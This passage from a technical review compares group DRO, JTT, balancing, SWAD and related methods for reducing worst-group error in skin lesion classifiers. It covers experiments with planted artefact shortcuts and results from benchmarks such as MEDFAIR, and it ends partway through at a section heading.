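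Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, use a smoother version of the idea. They consider all distributions within a set distance of the training data, and choose that distance based on the share of the smallest group they want to protect. Minimising the worst loss over these distributions amounts to ignoring examples whose loss is below a threshold and squaring the excess for the rest. They prove that this worst loss is an upper bound on the loss of every group of at least the chosen size.

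The ceiling is close to the true worst-group loss when members of a group all have similar losses. It can be far too high when a well-served group contains a few very hard cases, and training then concentrates on those cases instead of the badly served group. Hashimoto and colleagues mainly tested the method on an autocomplete system for tweets in two American dialects, where the median satisfaction of users assigned to the minority dialect rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5. They nevertheless call the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions, because the examples with high losses may not match the groups that people have reason to protect. Cancer diagnosis is presumably high-stakes too.

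Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove a more basic limit in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* If DRO lets the weight of each example vary separately, and each wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, the classifier with the lowest worst-case error also has the lowest average error, so DRO selects the ERM classifier.

The reason is that every wrong answer has the same loss, so the worst case shifts weight from right answers to wrong ones without regard to the patient's group. For one common measure of distance and moderate shifts, the worst-case error is

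average error + √δ × standard deviation of the error

where δ sets the size of the shift. When each image has its own weight, the standard deviation is over images, and it depends only on the average error. With δ = 0.5, classifier A has a worst-case error of 24.5% and B 27.6%, so this form of DRO selects A, as ERM does. When all images in a group must share one weight, the standard deviation is over groups. The worst-case errors are then 12.1% for A and 8.8% for B, and DRO selects B.

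Hu and colleagues' result is therefore an argument for group DRO, although critics sometimes cite it against DRO in general. They reached the same conclusion and proposed tying the weights to groups. On a dataset of letter images, linear models trained by ERM had an error of 36.6% under the worst shift in class proportions. Reweighting individual examples lowered this to 34.7%. Reweighting groups lowered it to 22.5% but raised the average error from 14.3% to 19.3%. On a dataset of satellite images, reweighting groups was no better than ERM.

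Their theorem does not fully rule out the label-free methods either, because networks train on the cross-entropy loss, which penalises badly wrong answers more than slightly wrong ones. For that kind of loss, they show that reweighting individual examples gives the same decisions as ERM when data and model flexibility are unlimited. For real models, reweighting is equivalent to ERM with a steeper loss, which is more sensitive to outliers such as photographs labelled with the wrong diagnosis.

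### Just Train Twice

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a simpler method, JTT. The developer trains a network by ERM for a limited time and lists the training images it misclassifies. The developer then trains a second network on the same data, repeating each listed image a fixed number of times. If the first network relies on a shortcut, most of its mistakes will be on images where the shortcut fails.

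On Waterbirds, the list contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, which made up 19.1% of the list but only 1.2% of the training data. Replacing each listed image with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.7 points, so the method seems to work by finding the right groups rather than particularly informative images.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on the three earlier benchmarks and on CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic online comments and the shortcut is a mention of a demographic group. The figures are again worst-group accuracies in percent.

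| Method | Group labels used in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| CVaR DRO | No | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
| JTT | No | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

JTT closed three-quarters of the difference between ERM and group DRO on average. CVaR DRO did much less, probably because it picks the worst images afresh at every step, so the selection keeps changing. When Liu and colleagues made JTT update its list every ten passes, its accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 77.1%. The ERM figure for Waterbirds is nine points higher than Sagawa and colleagues' best ERM result on the same benchmark, so these comparisons depend a lot on how well researchers train the baseline.

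JTT still needs some group labels. When Liu and colleagues chose its settings by average rather than worst-group accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, both below the ERM figures in the table. A small labelled validation set was enough, however. On Waterbirds, 119 images gave 86.9%, and half that number gave 76.0%. A dermatology team that can label skin type for only a few hundred images may do best to use them for validation.

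The time limit on the first network matters for the same reason as regularisation in group DRO. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) notes that JTT can fail if the first network overfits. A network that fits every training image makes no mistakes, so the list of misclassified images is empty.

### Different weights, same network

Perfect fit causes a further problem besides leaving no loss to reweight. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that a broad class of methods, including balancing and group DRO, can end up with practically the same model as ERM, however the weights change during training.

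In a simple example, a model has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and one training image with pixel values (1, 1) and a target of 2. The model predicts *a* + *b*. If both parameters start at zero, each training step raises both equally, so training ends at *a* = *b* = 1. The values *a* = 2 and *b* = 0 would fit just as well, but training never reaches them. Giving the image 19 times the weight leads to the same values in fewer steps.

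With more images, each step adds a multiple of every training image to the parameters, and the weights change the multiples. But if there are more parameters than images, and no image is a weighted sum of the others, only one combination of multiples fits all the images exactly. Every method that reaches a perfect fit from the same starting point therefore ends with the same parameters. Zhai and colleagues illustrate this with six images of handwritten digits, on which ERM, fixed weights and group DRO converge to the same parameters.

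They prove this for linear models with a squared loss, and extend it to fully connected networks, for which the difference from ERM vanishes as the layers become very wide. For linear classifiers with a cross-entropy loss, the parameters grow without limit, but all the methods converge to the same decision boundary, the one with the widest margin around the training examples. Mild regularisation changes little. If a regularised wide network trained with the squared loss still brings the training error below a small value ε, its predictions differ from those of ordinary ERM by at most order √ε. To make a substantial difference, regularisation therefore has to be strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data, which agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' experiments.

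The theorem may not apply to skin classifiers. Its proofs assume a linear model or an extremely wide fully connected network, trained indefinitely. Skin classifiers are typically networks of ordinary width with a different structure, and developers often stop training early. Group DRO's 17-point lead on Waterbirds with standard regularisation shows that a perfect fit in a real network doesn't always erase the difference. Zhai and colleagues accept that early stopping lets such methods beat ERM on some easy tasks, but cite two large comparisons from 2021 in which the methods mostly failed to beat ERM on realistic problems even with early stopping. The theorem is best read as a warning about long training with weak regularisation rather than as proof that group DRO must fail.

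It also suggests other remedies. Since the end point depends on the training images and the starting point, more images or better pretraining can change it when weights cannot. Another option is to change the loss to require a wider margin around examples from small groups.

*Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) avoids the problem by dividing the training data. One part trains the layers that extract features from an image, and the other retrains the final layer, which turns those features into a decision. The earlier layers have not memorised the second part, so the small group's errors there are more like its errors on new images. Nguyen reports that the method compares favourably with group DRO and JTT on standard image and text benchmarks and adds only one setting to tune.

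### High loss that no weighting can remove

A group's loss may also be high because its patients are harder to diagnose from a photograph or because its labels are wrong. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, separate this from the part of the loss that weights can change. With unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent any function, each group's cross-entropy loss is the sum of two terms:

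R₉ = uncertainty that remains given the image and the group + distance from the best predictor for the group

The weights affect only the second term. A flexible network does not have to trade one group off against another if the same image carries the same risk in every group, or if the image reveals the group. In both cases the second term is zero whatever the weights, so group DRO cannot help. In practice the data and the network are always limited, so group DRO could still help.

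Wrong labels raise the first term. Suppose that 20% of the labels for dark skin are wrong at random but the photographs are clear. Even a perfect classifier would then have a loss of about 0.50 on dark skin. The group DRO objective is the larger of the two groups' losses, so it would be about 0.50 whether the light-skin loss was 0.15 or 0.49. The algorithm moves nearly all the weight to dark skin, so the network learns little from the light-skin images. A flexible network can lower the dark-skin training loss below 0.50 only by memorising the wrong labels. Group adjustment may make this worse if the mislabelled group is also small.

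Martinez and colleagues offer a partial answer. They look for the lowest worst-group loss, but accept only classifiers for which no group's loss could be lowered without raising another's. This rules out raising the light-skin loss to 0.49 when no other group benefits. They also prove that no classifier with equal losses in all groups can have a lower loss for any group than the one their criterion selects. If a policy requires equality, one can therefore start from their classifier and deliberately worsen the results of the better-served groups. But they assume that the labels are trustworthy, so a group with bad labels would still receive too much weight.

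### Does simple balancing do as well?

Balancing gives each group equal weight throughout training. Sagawa and colleagues compared it with the other two methods, using the best settings for each. The figures are worst-group accuracies in percent.

| Benchmark | ERM | Balancing | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

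On the two image benchmarks, balancing achieved nearly nine-tenths of group DRO's improvement. The remaining differences of 3.4 and 5.6 points are not much larger than the sampling error of 1 to 3 points in each figure. Liu and colleagues add that on CivilComments, balancing labels but not groups gives about the same worst-group accuracy as group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues argued in 2022 that simple balancing is competitive with more elaborate methods on such benchmarks.

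MultiNLI is the best evidence that group DRO can improve on balancing. Balancing did slightly worse there than ERM, apparently because it overemphasised the rarest group at the expense of the others. Group DRO can correct this because it reduces a group's weight once that group's loss is lower than the rest.

In theory, some set of fixed group weights should often match group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues prove that such weights exist when the loss is convex. They also construct a non-convex example with two data points, where group DRO achieves a worst loss of 0.6 and every fixed weighting gives 1.0. Martinez and colleagues argue, in effect, that this example matters little for large networks. A sufficiently flexible class of networks is convex in its outputs, though not in its parameters, so some weighting should produce every Pareto-optimal trade-off between groups. That seems right about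 which classifiers exist, but it does not show that training will find them. In any case, nobody knows the right weights in advance, and group DRO searches for them.

Equal weights are a reasonable guess when the groups are about equally hard. Martinez and colleagues give a synthetic example in which one group's data are noisier and balancing the groups does not achieve the lowest possible worst-group loss. Group DRO should therefore improve on balancing mainly when one group is harder than the others but the network can still learn more about it. If the group is harder because of wrong labels or uninformative photographs, the extra weight brings little benefit.

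Pombo, Gray and colleagues (2023), in *Equitable modelling of brain imaging by counterfactual augmentation*, are sceptical of both approaches for medical images. They write that reweighting and resampling tend to lower overall performance, and that the improvement under the shifts common in clinical data is minor. They were proposing a rival method, which adds synthetic images to the training data, but their concern is fair. Waterbirds and CelebA have a known shortcut and a labelled group for every combination of shortcut and answer, but a set of skin images divided by skin type may have neither.

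## Experiments with shortcuts planted in skin images

Several teams have recreated the conditions of Waterbirds and CelebA in skin images. Some paste a bandage or a coloured square onto chosen photographs. Others split unaltered photographs between training and testing so that rulers appear with melanoma in one set and with benign lesions in the other. Either way, the researchers know which feature misleads the network and which images contradict that feature's link to the diagnosis.

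*Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) counted real dark corners in 9,187 of the 25,331 ISIC 2019 training images, ruler marks in 3,445 and ink in 621. Most artefacts have only a weak natural link with melanoma, so an ordinary test shows little about how much a network relies on them. Researchers can set the strength of that link by planting artefacts themselves. *ICON decomposition* (2026) inserted an artificial microscope-lens mark into a chosen share of one class's images, and the networks' reliance on the mark varied with that share.

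### Artefacts that change sides

*Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (Bissoto, Barata and colleagues, 2022) used real artefacts and manipulated only how the images were split between training and test sets. The task was to tell melanoma from benign lesions in ISIC 2019, excluding carcinomas, with 12,360 images for training and 6,182 for testing. The bias setting ranged from 0, which gave a random split, to 1, which strengthened most of the links between artefacts and diagnosis in the training set and reversed them in the test set. In the table below, a positive correlation means that the artefact is associated with melanoma.

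| Artefact | Random split, training | Full bias, training | Full bias, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners | 0.12 | 0.36 | −0.44 |
| Ruler | 0.14 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Hair | −0.10 | −0.28 | 0.30 |
| Gel border | 0.00 | 0.18 | −0.35 |
| Ink | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| Patches | −0.14 | −0.06 | −0.32 |
| Gel bubbles | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The reversal worked for the first five artefacts but not for patches or gel bubbles. Even this partial reversal reduced ERM's AUC to 0.58, close to chance, at full bias.

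For group DRO, Bissoto and colleagues treated each combination of artefacts and diagnosis as a separate group, such as melanomas with a ruler and dark corners but no other artefacts. Seven artefacts and two diagnoses allow 256 combinations, of which more than 90 occurred in the training set, with fewer than 140 images each on average. The artefact labels came from automatic classifiers, so some were presumably wrong. Group DRO nevertheless raised the AUC to 0.68. A method that needs no groups and blocks the network's most predictive features at each training step reached only 0.59.

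Bissoto and colleagues chose the settings on a random part of the biased training data, because a developer could not know in advance what an unbiased set would look like. When they chose the settings with access to the test distribution, group DRO reached 0.77, so realistic tuning achieved only about half of the possible gain.

Group DRO did worse than ERM when the bias was low. A setting of 0 is most like everyday practice, because the experiment is then an ordinary same-dataset test. Some of ERM's lead at low bias may be spurious, since relying on rulers raises the score whenever the test images have the same link between rulers and melanoma as the training images. But group DRO may also have become worse at recognising melanoma, and this test cannot distinguish the two explanations. The study also did not try simple balancing, which might account for part of group DRO's gain at full bias.

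### What the ERM network had already learned

Bissoto and colleagues also tried hiding the artefacts at test time, without changing the networks. They replaced everything outside the lesion's outline with random coloured noise and enlarged the lesion to fill the frame. At full bias, ERM's AUC rose from 0.58 to above 0.72 and group DRO's from 0.68 to 0.74, which left group DRO with an advantage of at most about 0.02.

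This result counts against the idea that ERM networks learn only the shortcut. The ERM network had learned useful features of melanoma from the biased data, but visible artefacts outweighed them. Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2023) built on this in *Test-Time Selection for Robust Skin Lesion Analysis*, using the same kind of split. In their method, a person marks points on the lesion and on the artefacts in each test image. The program then switches off 90% of the features in the network's last layer, keeping those that respond most to the lesion and least to the artefacts. An ERM network reached an AUC of 0.75 with 40 marked points per image and 0.72 with two, compared with 0.73 for noise masking.

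That is better than group DRO achieved alone, and training needs no group labels. However, somebody has to mark every new photograph. Masking the whole background also removes the healthy skin around the lesion, and that skin can help with some diagnoses, such as actinic keratosis, a rough patch caused by sun damage.

### Four other collections

The 2022 study then tested the same networks on four external datasets. Bissoto and colleagues plotted the results as noisy curves and described them in words, but gave no table of scores. The comparisons below are with ERM.

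| Test set | Images | Group DRO alone | Group DRO with masking | Artefacts shared with the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PH2 | 200 dermoscopic | Better at every level of training bias | Worse | Dark corners, hair |
| Derm7pt, dermoscopic | 872 | No gain | Worse | Hair, a few dark corners |
| Derm7pt, clinical | 839 | Better at high bias | Worse | Hair, a few dark corners |
| PAD-UFES-20 | 531 clinical | Not described | Better at every level | Ink, hair |

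Derm7pt images also contain rulers, but in a different style from ISIC's. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned to ignore the artefacts that defined the training groups, rather than to rely on medically meaningful features in general. Gains on a new collection then depend on whether it has the same artefacts.

The explanation is reasonable, but it rests on only four test sets, and the researchers proposed it after seeing the results. Hair was one of the artefacts used to define groups and appears in all four sets, yet group DRO did not improve performance on Derm7pt's dermoscopic images.

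The failure of masking on three of the four sets is harder to explain. Bissoto and colleagues doubted that the noise itself was the cause, since masking had worked so well on ISIC. They suspected that the networks also used many weak, unlabelled background cues, and that masking removed these too. If so, the unmasked scores of both ERM and group DRO on new collections are too optimistic. In 2023, however, Bissoto and colleagues suggested that the noise does make images look unlike the training data, so the cause remains uncertain.

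### Bandages on melanomas

In one widely used version of the ISIC data, about half of the benign images contain a coloured patch or bandage. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) reports that standard networks rely on the patch and lose accuracy on benign lesions without one. *Model Patching* (2020) describes the same difference in accuracy. These errors are false alarms. No malignant image contains a patch, so the original data cannot show whether a patch would make a network miss a melanoma, which is the more dangerous error.

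Kumar and colleagues filled the empty group, malignant with a bandage, by digitally adding bandages to a small number of malignant images. The other three groups (benign with a bandage, benign without, malignant without) had about 5,000 training images each. They compared ERM, balancing and group DRO with several other methods. One of the other methods, deep feature reweighting, trains a network by ERM and then retrains only its last layer on a balanced validation set. The average below is across the four groups.

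| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy on bandaged malignant lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.803 | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| Balancing | 0.793 | 0.593 | 0.593 |
| JTT | 0.790 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 0.871 | 0.758 | 0.865 |
| Group DRO | 0.846 | 0.760 | 0.763 |
| Group DRO with group adjustment | 0.866 | 0.786 | 0.803 |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 20 points and average accuracy by 4, so there was no levelling down. It beat balancing by 17 points, a far larger margin than on Waterbirds or CelebA.

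But the gain came about in an unexpected way. Kumar and colleagues tracked the group weights during training and found that plain group DRO gave extra weight to the two groups without bandages. Because the algorithm uses each group's average loss, the few bandaged malignant images count as much as a group of 5,000 from the start. The network soon fitted them, and their training loss fell below that of the unbandaged groups, so the algorithm moved weight away from them. They were still the group most at risk on new images, which is the problem group adjustment addresses.

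Kumar and colleagues adjusted each group's loss by adding 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of images in the group. With this adjustment, the group weights shifted heavily to the bandaged malignant images, and accuracy on them rose by a further 4 points. The added term is only about 0.014 for a group of 5,000, but once the training losses were close to zero, differences of this size were large enough to make the weights depend mainly on group size, which the developer knows before training starts.

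Kumar and colleagues do not discuss why plain group DRO outperformed balancing. Balancing gave the four groups equal weight and reached 0.593. Plain group DRO reached 0.760 after moving weight from the small group of bandaged malignant lesions to the unbandaged groups, so extra weight on the small group cannot explain its lead. Perhaps the shift helped by reducing the influence of the bandaged benign images, from which the network learns the shortcut. Differences in sampling or stopping time could also be responsible.

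JTT failed because its first network mostly picked out the wrong images. Bandaged malignant lesions made up only 1% to 3% of the images it misclassified, whereas waterbirds on land made up 19% of those misclassified in the Waterbirds dataset. Most of the errors on the skin images were presumably lesions that are hard to diagnose for ordinary medical reasons.

Deep feature reweighting had the highest accuracy on bandaged malignant lesions, although another group then became the worst. Since this method changes only the last layer, the ERM network's earlier layers must already have extracted adequate features, which agrees with the masking results. Kumar and colleagues also clustered the networks' internal features and measured how well the four groups separated. The score was 0.82 for ERM and 0.80 for group DRO, so group DRO changed the network's decisions but left the bandage nearly as visible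 in its features. Their own method combines group DRO with a penalty on features that reveal the bandage, then retrains the last layer. This method lowered the score to 0.72 and had the highest worst-group accuracy, 0.800.

### Stronger shortcuts

Group DRO needs images that contradict the shortcut, and its benefit shrinks as they become rarer. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, planted three shortcuts in 1,120 training images from ISIC 2017: faint noise over the whole image, a small square in a fixed position, and a square whose position varied. They set the strength of the link between shortcut and diagnosis at 75%, 85%, 95% or 100%, then measured the difference in sensitivity (smaller is better) between malignant images that fitted the link and those that contradicted it.

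| Strength | Noise: ERM | Noise: group DRO | Fixed square: ERM | Fixed square: group DRO | Varying square: ERM | Varying square: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 85% | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 95% | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.48 |

For the varying square, group DRO removed about two-thirds of the difference at the two lower strengths but only a third at 95%. For noise, it did no better than ERM at 95% and did worse at the lower strengths. The noise results are hard to interpret, since even a network trained on clean images had a difference of 0.41, probably because noise hides skin texture. At 100%, every image fits the shortcut, and Boland and colleagues left out group DRO.

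The researchers ran group DRO with its recommended settings and did not tune it for these images. Group DRO depends heavily on regularisation, so their results may understate how well it can perform. They were also testing their own method, in which a network trained on a shortcut-free fifth of the data guides a second network. At 95% strength, this method kept the difference at or below 0.10 for all three shortcuts, but it requires a set of images that someone has already checked.

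### Very few counterexamples and uncertain labels

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested correction methods with even less data. Their conditions resemble those of a developer with only a few images of cancer on dark skin, although the study used no skin images. Most tests used 1,000 images, with eight for training and two for validation in each small group. The tasks included finding breast cancer in tissue slides, where the shortcut was the colour tint of each hospital's slides, and judging the maturity of ovarian follicles, where the shortcut was follicle size.

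With correct group labels, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy in eight of nine tests. On the tissue slides, worst-group accuracy rose from 9% to 54% in a version where the shortcut worked for both diagnoses, and from 42% to 76% in a version where only one group was small. On follicles, a larger dataset with a natural shortcut, it rose from 48% to 67%. When the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was the person's sex, the gains were only one and two points.

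Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to networks they had already trained by ERM. Most of these networks fitted every training image, so little loss remained to reweight. Training with group DRO from the beginning might have worked better.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most successful method overall, with the highest average accuracy across the groups in six of the nine tests. It alters images until the network's diagnosis changes, then uses a teacher to check whether the true diagnosis has changed too. Images whose true diagnosis is unchanged are added to the training data, which gives the small groups new examples. However, Bender helped to invent the method, and the teacher in these tests was a network trained on unbiased data.

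When a small group has only two validation images, one more correct answer raises its accuracy by 50 points, and Delzer and Bender found that validation scores often predicted test scores poorly. They also tried replacing the true group labels with labels from a tool that clusters images by the parts the network relied on. The tool worked well only for the simplest shortcut. On the second version of the tissue slides, the worst-group accuracy of group DRO was 39% with the tool's labels and 76% with the true labels, compared with 42% with no correction. In a test on smiling faces, worst-group accuracy was 41% with the inaccurate labels and 5% with the true ones. This reversal suggests that luck in model selection played a large part in the results.

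### From bandages to skin types

In the bandage experiment, the researchers planted the fault themselves, and the groups identified it exactly. Such an experiment can show that group DRO reduces a network's reliance on a known shortcut when some training images contradict it, but not that a poor score on dark skin has a similar cause, or that grouping patients by skin type would separate the images on which a network fails. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which group DRO failed because the groups did not match the shortcut.

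Kumar and colleagues tested the same methods on Fitzpatrick17k, which had no planted shortcuts. They split the images into 18 groups by diagnosis (malignant, benign or non-neoplastic, meaning not a growth) and by the six skin types. They removed some images of types I–IV to reduce the imbalance between skin types, but kept the mix of diagnoses within each type. Non-neoplastic images made up 69.6% of type I and 83.5% of type VI, so skin type was a much weaker clue to the diagnosis than a bandage.

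The figures below are AUCs, with the skin type in Roman numerals.

| Training | Average | Worst group | Malignant, V–VI | Non-neoplastic, V–VI | Benign, II | Benign, VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.810 | 0.617 | 0.810 | 0.855 | 0.723 | 0.617 |
| Balancing | 0.803 | 0.673 | 0.853 | 0.853 | 0.673 | 0.697 |
| Group DRO | 0.800 | 0.640 | 0.848 | 0.825 | 0.673 | 0.700 |
| Group DRO with group adjustment | 0.780 | 0.647 | 0.877 | 0.788 | 0.647 | 0.710 |

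Group DRO improved the worst-group score by only 0.02 to 0.03, and balancing did better than either version of group DRO. These differences are uncertain, since the worst-group scores of ERM, balancing and plain group DRO varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04.

The individual groups' results changed more than the worst-group score shows. Under ERM, the worst group was benign lesions on type VI skin. Group DRO with adjustment raised that group's AUC by 0.09, but the AUC for benign lesions on type II skin fell by 0.08, making it the new worst group. In the bandage experiment, by contrast, only one group needed improvement, and improving it did not lower performance on the others.

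All three reweighting methods improved the AUC for cancer on dark skin, which is probably the most important result for patients. For types V–VI, the AUC rose from 0.810 under ERM to 0.848 with plain group DRO, 0.853 with balancing and 0.877 with adjusted group DRO. Plain group DRO therefore had no advantage over balancing. It was also erratic on type VI alone, where its mean AUC for cancer was 0.81 with a standard deviation of 0.10.

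With the adjustment, AUC for non-neoplastic disease fell from 0.855 to 0.788 on dark skin (types V–VI) and hardly changed on types I–II (0.777 to 0.782). The gap between the best- and worst-served skin types for this class shrank from 0.083 to 0.030, almost entirely through levelling down. Averaged over the three diagnostic classes, the gap was 0.149 for ERM, 0.102 for balancing and 0.082 for group DRO with adjustment, although balancing had the better worst-group AUC.

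## Comparisons within a single skin dataset

Kumar and colleagues were testing their own method, and researchers may tune their own methods more carefully than rival ones. Zong and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer in MEDFAIR by giving every method the same number of tuning runs. They trained more than 7,000 networks to compare eleven methods on ten medical imaging datasets, including HAM10000 and Fitzpatrick17k.

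### How the benchmark works

Besides ERM, balancing and group DRO, the benchmark includes five methods designed to remove group information from the network's features, and one that gives each group its own final layer. The other two, SWAD and SAM, do not use group labels and search for parameters that still work well when changed slightly.

The researchers used an automatic search to try 20 settings for each method, dataset and attribute. They then trained the network with three random seeds and averaged the scores. All the skin classifiers were ResNet-18 networks, which are small by current standards, and were pretrained on everyday photographs.

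ERM and group DRO each had 20 tuning runs, but these covered group DRO's settings much more thinly because it had three to search (the learning rate, the group adjustment and the penalty on large parameters), while ERM had only the learning rate. Group DRO's search did allow penalties up to 1,000 times the usual size, as strong as the one that worked on CelebA.

Unlike ordinary ERM, the ERM in this benchmark used group labels to decide when to stop training and which network to keep, although its loss did not use them. Every method stopped training when the worst-group AUC on the validation images had not improved for five passes, and the researchers then chose the settings with the best worst-group AUC. The benchmark therefore compares two ways of using group labels, and a developer who ignores groups altogether might get worse results than the ERM figures suggest.

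### Results on skin images

The table gives AUCs multiplied by 100, in the order overall / worst group / gap.

| Method | Fitzpatrick17k, by skin type | HAM10000, by age | HAM10000, by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 91.5 / 90.7 / 3.7 | 90.0 / 77.5 / 14.7 | 85.2 / 83.1 / 3.3 |
| Balancing | 90.0 / 88.3 / 6.2 | 90.1 / 82.7 / 9.7 | 86.9 / 85.0 / 3.1 |
| Group DRO | 92.0 / 90.0 / 5.7 | 89.3 / 80.0 / 13.0 | 87.0 / 85.9 / 1.8 |
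| SWAD | 93.3 / 90.9 / 6.8 | 89.6 / 86.7 / 5.7 | 91.4 / 91.1 / 0.4 |

Group DRO slightly lowered the AUC for the worst-served skin type and widened the gap between the best- and worst-served types. Of the ten alternatives to ERM, only SWAD did better than ERM on the worst-served type, by 0.3 points, but it also widened the gap because it improved the best-served type much more. These worst-group AUCs are far higher than those Kumar and colleagues found on the same collection, mainly because the benchmark did not split each skin type by diagnosis and counted rashes as benign.

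ERM had the most room for improvement on age. Worst-group AUC rose by 2.5 points with group DRO, 5.2 with balancing and 9.1 with SWAD. For sex, group DRO's gain was 2.8 points, but there are good reasons to doubt it.

ERM does not use age or sex in its loss, so its results in the two HAM10000 columns come from the same method on the same task with almost the same images. But its overall AUC is 90.0 in one column and 85.2 in the other. This difference must come from the learning rate, the stopping time and chance, and it is larger than any effect of group DRO in the table. All ten alternatives beat ERM on the worst-served sex, probably because the ERM result is poor rather than because all ten methods are good. In an appendix, Zong and colleagues report another ERM result for sex, with an overall AUC of 87.2 and a worst-group AUC of 86.5. Group DRO is slightly below that worst-group AUC, and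 only SWAD and SAM are still above it.

Small test groups add to the uncertainty. The researchers held back a random tenth of the images for testing. Three shares in their table of age bands seem to be in the wrong rows, since the bands match the dataset's malignancy rate of 14.5% only after those shares are swapped. With that correction, patients aged 20 to 40 contribute about 93 malignant images, of which about nine would be in the test set. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 80 from so few cancers has a standard error of about 9 points. The error is about the same for type VI skin in Fitzpatrick17k, which has six malignant test images. Comparing two methods on the same images is more precise, but a difference of 0.7 points between ERM and group DRO is still far too small to interpret.

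The HAM10000 labels are a separate problem because the benchmark counts basal cell carcinoma as benign, which penalises a network that correctly gives this cancer a high score. These images make up about 6% of the "benign" class, so they could lower the overall AUC by up to 6 points. The effect would be larger in older age bands if this cancer is more common there, and some of the age gap may come from the labels. All the methods used the same labels, but the errors may have affected them differently, because a method that gives more weight to older patients also gives more weight to these errors.

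### Finer groups

To find out why balancing did not help more, Zong and colleagues also compared balancing by group, by diagnosis and by both on HAM10000. When patients were grouped by age, balancing by both raised the worst-group AUC from 77.5 to 85.0, close to SWAD's 86.7. This suggests that differences in malignancy rates between age bands are part of the problem. Group DRO might also have done better with groups that combined age and diagnosis, but the benchmark did not include diagnosis in its groups.

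Balancing finer groups does not always help. When the researchers divided patients into eight groups by age and sex, balancing the groups lowered the worst-group AUC from 78.6 to 69.3. Balancing diagnosis as well gave 75.1, and SWAD gave 81.3. The worst-served group, men aged 40 to 60, was neither the smallest nor the one with the most uneven mix of diagnoses. The researchers concluded that imbalance was only one cause of the gap, and suggested that unrecorded skin type might be another. Chance is also a plausible explanation, since each group had few cancers in the test set.

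### What SWAD does differently

SWAD stands for "stochastic weight averaging densely", where "weight" means a parameter of the network rather than the importance of a group. Ordinary training keeps the parameters from a single point, usually the one with the best validation score. SWAD averages the parameters from every step in a long stretch of training, and the validation loss determines where that stretch begins and ends.

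If the best value of one parameter is 2.0 and training keeps overshooting it, the value might move between 1.8 and 2.2. Stopping at any one step could leave it at either end, but its average over many steps is close to 2.0. With millions of parameters, averaging tends to find a flat region of the loss, where small changes in the parameters barely change the loss. The theory is that new patients shift the loss slightly, and that a network in a flat region loses less accuracy as a result.

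SWAD, the most successful method in the benchmark, still trains on the average loss over all images, so it is a variant of ERM. It needs no group labels during training, although Zong and colleagues used them to choose its settings. They suggest that SWAD works because it does not assume any particular cause of the gap. A developer could in principle also average the parameters of a network trained by group DRO, but the benchmark did not include that combination.

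### What "no significant difference" means here

The benchmark's best-known conclusion is that no method significantly outperformed ERM. To test this, Zong and colleagues ranked the eleven methods from 1 (best) to 11 on each of 18 combinations of dataset and attribute, then compared the average ranks. For worst-group AUC, the average rank was 2.8 for SWAD, 5.1 for ERM, 5.7 for group DRO and 6.1 for balancing.

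With eleven methods and 18 combinations, the usual formula for a test of this kind requires average ranks about 3.6 places apart for significance at the 5% level. SWAD was 2.3 places ahead of ERM, so the difference was not significant. But SWAD had the higher worst-group AUC in 14 of the 18 combinations, and a sign test on these two methods alone gives a *p*-value of about 0.03.

That figure is too favourable to SWAD, because SWAD was selected as the best of ten alternatives after the results were known. The 18 combinations also come from only nine datasets, so they are not independent. Even so, the benchmark gives some reason to think SWAD is better than ERM, and the lack of a significant difference is not evidence that the two are equal.

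Group DRO, by contrast, beat ERM on the worst group in eight combinations and lost in ten, so a more powerful test would probably not have found a consistent advantage. The differences ranged from a loss of 20 points to a gain of 12, with both extremes on the same 550 brain scans. An average over such varied data could hide a real benefit on a particular kind of image, but the three skin results show no clear sign of one. The benchmark's external tests used only chest X-rays and brain scans, so they provide no direct evidence about skin.

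Pfohl and colleagues reported a similar result in 2022 for predictions from electronic health records. They compared DRO with several variations on standard training and found that, with few exceptions, no approach did better for every patient group than standard training on all the data.

### Choosing a network by its worst group

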